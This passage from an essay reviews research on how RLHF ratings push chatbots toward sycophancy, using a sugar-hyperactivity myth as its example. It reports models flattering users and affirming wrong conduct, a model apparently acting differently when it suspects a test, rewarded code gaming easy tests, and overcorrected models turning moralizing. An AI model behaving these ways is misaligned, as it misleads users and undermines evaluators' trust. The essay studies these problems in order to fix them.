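AI judges can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained copies of a small Llama model using an AI judge with written grading criteria instead of human raters. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, they rewarded one copy for showing the value and another for showing its opposite. The criteria for social harmony, written by another AI model, favoured avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the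 time, compared with 36.9% for copies trained to show the opposites. The researchers had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. Among values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

Some inappropriate agreement appears only when the chatbot has information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite such agreement, each written for an invented person. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect on the rate.

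The increase shrank when other text separated the profile from the message. With a long run of mathematics, science and coding questions in between, the rate was only 2.4 points above the level with no added text. Because the researchers used the same trained model with and without the profile, differences in ratings can't explain the change, though past training may explain why models respond to profiles this way. The people and profiles were synthetic, so the figures don't show how often this happens to real users.

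### Telling the causes apart

Each suspected cause calls for a different comparison, preferably on questions like the original sugar example, where the user expresses no opinion.

| Suspected cause | Comparison | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | One model before and after post-training | The misconception is already there and doesn't become more common |
| In-the-moment ratings | Two copies trained on ratings of the same answers, one set made on the spot and one after raters read the evidence | The copy trained on immediate ratings repeats more misconceptions, mainly ones its raters believed |
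| Warmth | Copies trained on warm and neutral versions of the same answers | The warm copy makes more errors |
| Personalization | One trained model with and without a user profile | Errors rise only when the profile is present |

The causes can also combine. To separate the direct effect of raters' beliefs from an indirect effect through warmth, an experimenter would have to show raters equally warm answers to compare.

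Step 5 most needs the comparison of ratings. The shop experiment by Liang and colleagues came close to making this comparison, but its simulated raters learned only how purchases had turned out, so none corrected a misconception before rating. The share of models' misconceptions that comes from ratings is therefore still unknown.

### Where current models have improved

Newer models make fewer factual errors and agree less often with false claims. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on several measures of honesty in April 2026. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the results, reports that the model scored 80.0% on questions with false premises, up from 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, correct answers rose from about 46% to 70.2%. On MASK, which tests honesty under pressure, the model matched the previous best score of 95.4%.

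Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6 on sycophancy and made-up information, but replies that were too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing became slightly more common. A developer trying to make a model agree less can go too far, and contradicting users who are right doesn't help them.

When given no profile, the 14 models in the profile experiment, most of them older than these, agreed inappropriately at rates from 0.18% to 47.88%. Some Claude models had rates near the low end. Anthropic uses human preference data in training, so a company can use such data and still produce a model that rarely agrees when it shouldn't.

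Good test results may also overstate how well a model behaves in ordinary use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of the newer Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5, an automated review of the model's internal activity linked a concrete choice to signs that the model was treating the situation as a test. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If this awareness makes the model more careful about agreeing with people, real users may meet more sycophancy than the tests detect.

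These figures also cover only part of step 5. They include hard factual questions, false premises and pressure from users, but they don't separately test for myths that raters are likely to believe. A model could improve on all of them and still repeat a popular error when a user asks a neutral question.

### What affirmation does to users

Models' advice about personal conflicts is harder to judge because developers can rarely look up a right answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average.

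On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' average was higher by 48%, apparently meaning percentage points. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They selected posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the poster was zero by design. Models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. The result held up when the researchers compared the models with crowdworkers instead of Reddit users, who may have unusual standards.

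The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

People who got affirming replies felt more strongly that they were in the right. On a seven-point scale, they scored about 2.0 and 1.5 points higher than the other group in the imagined disputes and 1.0 higher in the live chats. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the live chats. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read affirming replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read critical ones.

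Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the affirming chatbots more and were more inclined to use them again. Many called these chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest", much as participants in Rathje and colleagues' political experiments considered agreeing chatbots unbiased. Making the replies friendlier, or telling people that a human had written them, didn't significantly change the replies' effect on conviction or willingness to repair the conflict.

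The experiments had no neutral group, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The differences could therefore come from affirmation making people surer of themselves, criticism making them less sure, or both. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to stand firm. The researchers mostly measured what people intended to do rather than what they later did.

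Immediately after reading, participants rated the quality of replies higher when they defended conduct that most outsiders had judged wrong. A company that trained on those ratings would be rewarding affirmation. But each participant was rating a reply about their own conduct, real or imagined, so the experiments provide little evidence of how a contractor with no stake in the dispute would have rated it.

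### Do stronger beliefs return as ratings?

Affirmation might reinforce itself. Suppose a parent half believes the sugar myth and a chatbot confirms it. The parent becomes surer, and later gives a thumbs up to an answer that blames sugar and a thumbs down to one that doesn't. The company trains on those ratings, and the next version of the chatbot blames sugar more often. Cheng and colleagues warn of this kind of feedback loop, and think training for immediate satisfaction has probably already pushed models toward appeasement.

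Their experiments and those of Rathje and colleagues directly support the claim that affirmation affects conviction. Both measured the effect soon after people had used a chatbot, so it may fade before the next rating.

A related loop can run inside a conversation, without any retraining. *The AI remembers you but the governance audit doesn't* describes a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues at MIT in which even a perfectly rational user who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic can spiral into false beliefs. This can happen even if the user sees only true information, because the chatbot can mislead by mentioning only the facts that support the user's view.

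It is plausible that a firmer belief then changes how a person rates models, but nobody has measured this effect. By the earlier Bayesian calculation, a rater who becomes surer of a claim should trust a model that contradicts it less. In Chatbot Arena, raters favoured agreement more when the user seemed closed to correction, but nobody knows whether a chatbot had made those users so sure. The quality ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments don't establish the effect either, because people may simply have enjoyed the replies they had just read.

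An experimenter could test this link by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that affirms a false claim or one that corrects it. A week later, both groups would rate new answers about the claim without knowing their source. If the group whose chatbot affirmed the claim rated answers that repeated it higher than the other group did, the stronger belief would have carried over into their ratings.

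Companies put user ratings into training, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Their effect on the model depends on the reward gap, and the tests with Claude 2 gave mixed results. Measuring the whole loop would require following the same users through successive versions of a model trained on their ratings, and nobody appears to have done this.

Even a complete loop need not run out of control. Suppose a model starts endorsing a false belief 1 percentage point more often, and the resulting ratings add $k$ points in the next version, $k^2$ in the one after that, and so on. If $k$ is below 1, the total rise is

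$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}.$$

With $k = 0.2$ the rise levels off at 1.25 points, and with $k = 0.8$ at 5 points. The rise keeps growing only if $k$ reaches 1, and then it continues until something else stops it. The value of $k$ depends on every link, so it will be small if people forget what the chatbot told them, rarely rate answers on the same subject, or supply only a small part of the reward. Heavy optimization would raise it. No one has estimated $k$ for a real chatbot.

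People can also interrupt the loop, as OpenAI did within days when GPT-4o's flattery became obvious. But they are less likely to notice a model drifting slowly toward a claim that users, raters and the company's own testers all believe.

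## Ways of collecting ratings that come closer to considered judgment

When users, raters and testers all believe the same false claim, nobody at the company is likely to notice a model learning to repeat it, so developers would do better to improve the ratings before training on them. The right change depends on why the ratings went wrong. Evidence helps a rater who lacks a fact, and more time helps one who is hurried, but neither is enough for a rater who can't follow the answer. Showing raters what an answer led to, as in the shop experiment, works only where the consequences are visible.

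### Supplying the facts

One remedy is to help raters look things up. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind. Online participants judged whether sentences from Gemini's replies were accurate, and the researchers compared their verdicts with labels from high-quality raters. Participants who did their own research were right 75.1% of the time. An AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted what it found and reasoned its way to a verdict was right 87.7% of the time.

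The researchers then tested raters on the sentences on which the AI fact-checker was least confident. Nine groups of raters saw different parts of its output, and a tenth worked unaided. Showing search results with quoted passages, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that raised accuracy significantly. Where the AI's verdict was right, raters who saw the passages were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. Where the verdict was wrong, the passages did not reduce accuracy (64.0% with them, 61.5% unaided). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% where the verdict was right, but lowered it below the unaided level where the verdict was wrong.

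The benefit didn't last. When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, who had more practice by then, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quoted passages no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full output made raters less accurate. Some of the rise may come from weaker raters dropping out, but practice may improve accuracy at least as much as a tool does.

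Other studies also favour evidence over explanations. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against documents. Retrieved passages and AI-written explanations both made them faster without reducing their overall accuracy. But with explanations, people accepted more answers and caught fewer of the AI's errors, while with passages they tended to trust the AI too little. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted an AI fact-checker more made less use of the underlying evidence. Supplying evidence therefore helps least with raters who trust the AI most, though trust accounted for only about 8% of the variation in how much people used the evidence.

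The sentences in the DeepMind experiment came from ordinary Gemini replies, not a list of popular myths. A rater who has believed the sugar myth since childhood may read a quoted trial less charitably than a passage about an unfamiliar subject.

Expert raters already know the relevant facts. A paediatrician who knows the sugar trials, for example, doesn't need a search tool. But experts are expensive, know only one or two subjects well, and can share their profession's mistakes. They may also favour technical answers that the user couldn't follow.

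Developers can also collect separate scores for accuracy and preference, as HelpSteer does. This achieves little if the same person gives both, because a rater who believes the myth will also mark answer A, which blames sugar, as accurate. Fact-checkers could instead score accuracy while ordinary raters score everything else, and the developer could subtract $w$ points from any answer the fact-checkers mark as false. If 70% of raters prefer A, it leads by 0.85 points, so any $w$ above 0.85 puts the correct answer B ahead. Unlike the agreement penalty, this method doesn't require detecting the user's opinion, and it works when the user has only asked a question. It still depends on the fact-checkers being right. A deduction large enough to outweigh a firmly held belief can also let a dull or evasive answer with no errors beat a useful one with a trivial error.

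### Time, written reasons and what raters see first

In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave people far more time than most raters get. They paid 106 freelancers to work through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was to be right. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that these answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the ..." (the true figure was 75%). After giving a second estimate, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final one.

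Researching the questions made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. After hours of research, they were right about 74% of the time, no better than if they had accepted every answer. Ten other people, who searched without seeing any AI answer, averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers, but two others scored only 50% and 58%.

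Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias. A long wrong answer usually contains many true claims, and each one a reader confirms can make the conclusion seem more credible. For example, someone checking answer A would quickly find that sugar raises blood glucose, which is true but doesn't show that sugar makes children hyperactive. But the sources on hard questions may also be misleading, in which case people would have grown surer of the wrong option even without seeing GPT-4's answer. The experiment can't rule this out, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to research with or without that answer.

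In a test of one countermeasure, half of the participants received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list didn't help. Among the first 67 participants, those who had it did slightly worse than those who didn't (72% versus 74%). Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to be useful to a non-expert, and following a list may have distracted people from their own doubts.

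For the remaining 39 participants, the researchers made written reasons compulsory, allowed more than 20 minutes and paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Few people used the extra time. The list no longer hurt participants' performance but didn't improve it, and research still raised their confidence in wrong answers. Because the researchers made these changes together, their effects can't be separated. Participants also still read GPT-4's answer before they began their research. Raters have to read two answers to compare them, but a company could have them research the question first.

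The experiments with jams and college courses are also evidence against asking raters for reasons. Written reasons may still help the developer see whether a rater chose B for its accuracy or its length.

A cheaper way to check for haste is to show raters some pairs again a few days later, with the two answers in reverse order. Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating only a small subset to limit the cost. For example, repeating 200 of 10,000 comparisons would add only 2% to the work. They also found that raters' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a company can't avoid the problem by screening applicants for them. But a rater with a firm false belief will pass the check by making the same wrong choice both times, and nobody has yet shown that discarding inconsistent ratings produces a better reward model.

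### Beliefs and moods that raters share

When strangers rate the answers instead of the users who wrote the prompts, the users' stake in being right no longer affects the ratings. As the earlier calculation showed, this helps much more with unusual beliefs than with popular ones. A more varied pool of raters can help with a belief that is popular in one country or profession and rare in another. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend representative pools partly because Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries, showed the weakest preference for agreement. However, the many ties in that dataset make this weak evidence.

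Fact-checkers can also label claims before anyone rates the answers. They would mark the claim about sugar as false, and the developer would then check how often raters had favoured answers that endorse false claims and give those comparisons less weight. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose rebalancing data like this. Their AI grader, which judges whether an answer agrees inappropriately, matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples, so a company could label large numbers of claims.

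The method fails for claims that don't fit the labels "true" and "false". The Meta grader needed separate labels for claims that are contested, based on values or impossible to verify. Good test cases are also scarce. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that few datasets contain questions on which people hold strong, differing beliefs and experts have already checked the answers, so the study used claims about COVID-19.

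Raters may share working conditions as well as beliefs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who spend their days reading distressing material may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort. In their model, if raters make a fraction $f$ of ratings under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by $\delta$, that answer's overall share of choices rises by $f\delta$. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, a 50% share becomes 53%, which gives the answer a lead of 0.12 points. At an optimization pressure of 5, that lead multiplies the answer's odds by about 1.8.

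Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't remove this shift. It would also add less information than hiring the same number of independent raters. If raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation between ratings within a group is 0.1, then 1,000 raters provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that checks finished models for traces of rater strain. It would give each model 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others purely factual, and measure how soon and how strongly the replies validate the user's feelings. Excess validation on only the distressing prompts would fit the hypothesis better than a generally warm tone would. The paper reports no results from real data. Its planned pilot uses three versions of Tülu 3, an open model, and would show whether the measurements are reliable but not whether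 rater strain affected the models. A direct test needs records of what each rater had been reading and for how long, and those records belong to the companies.

### Critiques and debate

Some answers are too difficult for raters to judge, even with time and a search engine. One remedy is an AI-written critique that lists an answer's faults, so the rater only has to confirm them. OpenAI's CriticGPT wrote such critiques and outperformed individual people, but Jain and colleagues note that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

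A critique can also mislead a rater who can't check it. Debate is meant to prevent this by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, hoping each side would expose the other's false claims, but the method works only if true answers are easier to defend than false ones.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people whose prior beliefs they had recorded. The topics were scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as supersonic passenger aircraft, and the researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief. Some participants chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from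 41.3% to 57.6%. Others questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group's advantage over the single-adviser group is less certain than its rise. The two groups finished only 9 points apart, each had fewer than 100 people, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started below 50%.

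A rise from 41% to 58% matters especially when judgments are combined by majority vote, because it crosses the 50% threshold in Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 independent judges are each right 41.3% of the time, their majority is right about 4% of the time. At 57.6%, it is right about 94% of the time. Real judges' mistakes are correlated, so the gain would be smaller, and a majority vote can't help on topics where most people are still wrong after the debate. When Carro and colleagues combined judgments in small groups and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

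Confidence also helped identify correct judgments. Among people who had read a debate alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% of judgments were right. Of the judgments made with confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right, but these made up little more than a quarter of the total. A company could train on only the confident judgments, but it would have to discard most of the data.

Other experiments are less encouraging. In one condition of the DeepMind study, raters read two AI write-ups with opposite verdicts on the same sentence and were no more accurate than unaided raters. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, with 192 people, reading an argument for each option before talking to a chatbot produced no significant gain overall. It helped in the minority of cases where the chatbot was wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

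None of these topics closely resembles the sugar myth. Few people have spent years believing that supersonic airliners never flew, and no everyday experience seems to confirm that belief the way children's birthday parties seem to confirm the sugar myth.

### Teaching people how to rate

Raters also have to decide what "better" means. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, studied whether a company can change how people turn what they value into choices, without changing what they value. Participants compared short journeys by a delivery vehicle on a grid. A journey lost 1 point for each move and gained 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. One journey might collect coins without getting closer to the goal, while another headed straight for the goal but hadn't yet reached it. A person who adds up the points so far prefers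 the first journey, while a person who judges the quality of the decisions prefers the second.

An RLHF algorithm has to assume that people use one of these rules, and learns the wrong lesson if they use the other. The researchers tried three ways of getting people to follow a given rule:

- Displaying each journey's score under the rule brought people's choices closer to it. This is only a proof of concept, because in real training nobody knows the true scores.
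- Teaching people to calculate the score also worked. When they moved on to a different game, the habit carried over for the simple rule of adding up points but not for the harder rule about decisions, perhaps because learning it had tired them.
- Changing only the question had a small effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted choices significantly toward the points rule, while asking about "better decision-making" did not significantly shift them toward the other.

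The training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people in each group. Better-matched choices usually produced better learned rewards, but teaching the points rule made the learned rewards worse in the original game.

A chatbot company could borrow the idea by replacing "Which answer do you prefer?" with "Which answer would you want to have received once you had checked it?" Raters would then be asked for a considered preference, but they might not have the knowledge to form one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught every participant what coins and goals were worth, whereas a rater who has never heard of the sugar trials would still pick A.

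### AI judges and written rules

An AI judge doesn't get tired, and it can search for every claim. The DeepMind fact-checker was more accurate than the average rater. The researchers raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3% by using its verdict where it was confident and people's majority verdict elsewhere, or to 91.3% when the people had quoted evidence. But an AI judge that has learned a popular myth from its training text may be confidently wrong, and such a system would then not pass the question to a person.

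Debate didn't reliably correct AI judges either. When Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief in its instructions, it chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before reading a debate and 8.1% afterwards. Some other models improved, so the effect of debate depends on which model is judging.

AI judges can pass their own habits on to the models they help train. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tülu 3. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if such a judge has learned to favor validating responses, it could pass that tendency on to a model that the original raters never influenced.

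Written rules can introduce a bias of their own. In the Meta experiment that trained copies of a small Llama model to show a value or its opposite, Claude Opus wrote the grading rules, or rubrics. The researchers' request didn't mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views" and marked down those that "challenge the user's position".

The average gap in inappropriate agreement between the two kinds of copy grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps to 1.07 after 250 and 2.95 after 1,000, as one would expect if optimization were amplifying a small bias. By the end, the gap was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

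Because the researchers had picked values likely to encourage agreement, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens. The effect was also small compared with the baseline, since a copy trained with a neutral rubric agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time. Rubrics have a practical advantage over raters because a developer can read them. Anyone reviewing the supportiveness rubric could have spotted the line about challenging users and quickly rewritten it, whereas finding out what a thousand raters believe about sugar would take a survey.

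### Rewards that a program can check

When a program can check the answer, the reward doesn't depend on what a rater believes. A proof checker rejects a proof that divides by zero, however elegant it looks. But this protection depends on how good the check is. Wen and colleagues showed this in a programming experiment that rewarded any code that passed the two easiest tests, even if it would fail harder ones.

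A developer could fix part of the sugar problem this way, by writing a thousand questions about common myths with an answer key and rewarding correct replies. But someone has to choose the questions and get the key right, and a myth that nobody at the company doubts won't be on the list. A key also can't be used to judge everything in an open-ended reply. An answer could say that sugar doesn't cause hyperactivity and then give three paragraphs of advice on keeping children away from it. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that preference ratings remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation, where there is often no key to write.

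Adding checkable rewards doesn't erase the effects of earlier ratings either. Tülu 3 used checkable rewards in its last stage of training, but that stage started from a model already trained on preferences. The component that estimated future rewards also started as a reward model trained on preferences. Rewarding correct answers in mathematics is unlikely to change what a model tells parents about sugar.

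### Why nobody can calculate considered preferences from ratings

It would be cheaper to leave the ratings as they are and correct them afterwards with a good theory of human error. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a result that limits this approach in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person with two parts. A reward function $R$ represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$ turns wants into actions, mistakes included. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour,

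$$\pi = p(R).$$

Many different pairs of $p$ and $R$ produce the same $\pi$. The person might want exactly what they choose and never err, want the reverse and always pick the worst option, or want nothing at all and act from habit. Under all three accounts, the person would do the same thing in every possible situation, so watching them for longer can't show which account is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, doesn't help here. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and by that measure the absurd accounts are almost as simple as the simplest account that fits. A realistic account of a person, with particular desires and biases, probably takes a longer program to describe, so preferring simplicity could favour the absurd accounts.

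Two raters show what this means for RLHF. Maria and Tom each prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time. Maria has never heard of the sugar trials, and if she knew about them she would choose A only 25% of the time. Tom knows about the trials but has a difficult son, and he finds it comforting to read that sugar is to blame. Write each rater's observed preference as the sum of a considered preference and an error, both in log-odds:

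$$\text{Maria: } 0.85 = -1.10 + 1.95, \qquad \text{Tom: } 0.85 = 0.85 + 0.$$

The dataset contains only the 0.85. A reward model trained on it gives A the same lead whether the choices came from Maria or Tom, because the Bradley–Terry formula treats errors as random noise around what people want. A developer who subtracted 1.95 for both raters to correct for misinformation would be right about Maria but wrong about Tom.

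Showing Maria and Tom the trials would distinguish them, since Maria would usually switch to B and Tom wouldn't. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because choices made after reading the trials are also behaviour, and someone could still insist that Maria was right the first time and the trials confused her. We reject that reading because we assume that relevant, true information improves a choice. That assumption is part of how we define a considered preference and doesn't come from the data. It is easy to defend for sugar, but harder for a patient who would rather not learn about an incurable disease.

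### The sugar comparison redesigned

In the original comparison, a rater who believed the myth read two answers, picked A and moved on. A company that wanted a more considered judgment could proceed as follows.

1. Before anyone rates, fact-checkers identify the claim on which the answers disagree, label it false and save short quotations from the trials.
2. The company makes the two answers equally warm, clear and long, so that a preference for kindness doesn't pass for a belief about sugar.
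3. It recruits raters who didn't write the prompt, from several countries and vendors, after asking them weeks earlier how likely they think it is that sugar makes children hyperactive.
4. Each rater reads the question and the quotations before seeing either answer. The quotations come without an AI's verdict.
5. The rater then says which answer they would want to have received, and how sure they are. A few pairs return days later in reverse order.

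The company could also have a random control group read something irrelevant instead of the quotations, to see how much the evidence changed the ratings and whose ratings it changed.

The evidence doesn't have to persuade everyone. The table uses the earlier training formula, with a pressure of 5 and a starting model that blames sugar 20% of the time.

| Raters who choose A | Trained model blames sugar |
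|---|---|
| 70% | 95% |
| 55% | 41% |
| 45% | 8% |
| 25% | 0.1% |

If the quotations reduce the share of raters who choose the myth from 70% to 55%, training still makes the model worse than it was at the start, but if they reduce it to 45%, training makes the model better.

This careful procedure takes longer than a quick comparison, but a company needs it only where two answers contradict each other on a matter of fact. If that happens in 5% of comparisons and the procedure takes five times as long, total rating time rises by 20%. An AI fact-checker could pick out those pairs, although it would miss any in which both answers repeat the same myth.

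Some raters would still choose A after reading the quotations. The company can ask them whether they now think that sugar makes children hyperactive. Those who say yes may distrust the trials or may not have understood them, and a clearer account might help. More evidence wouldn't help those who say no, because they are in Tom's position and want reassurance. A better version of B could reassure them by explaining that parties excite most children and that a wild afternoon doesn't mean they are bad parents.
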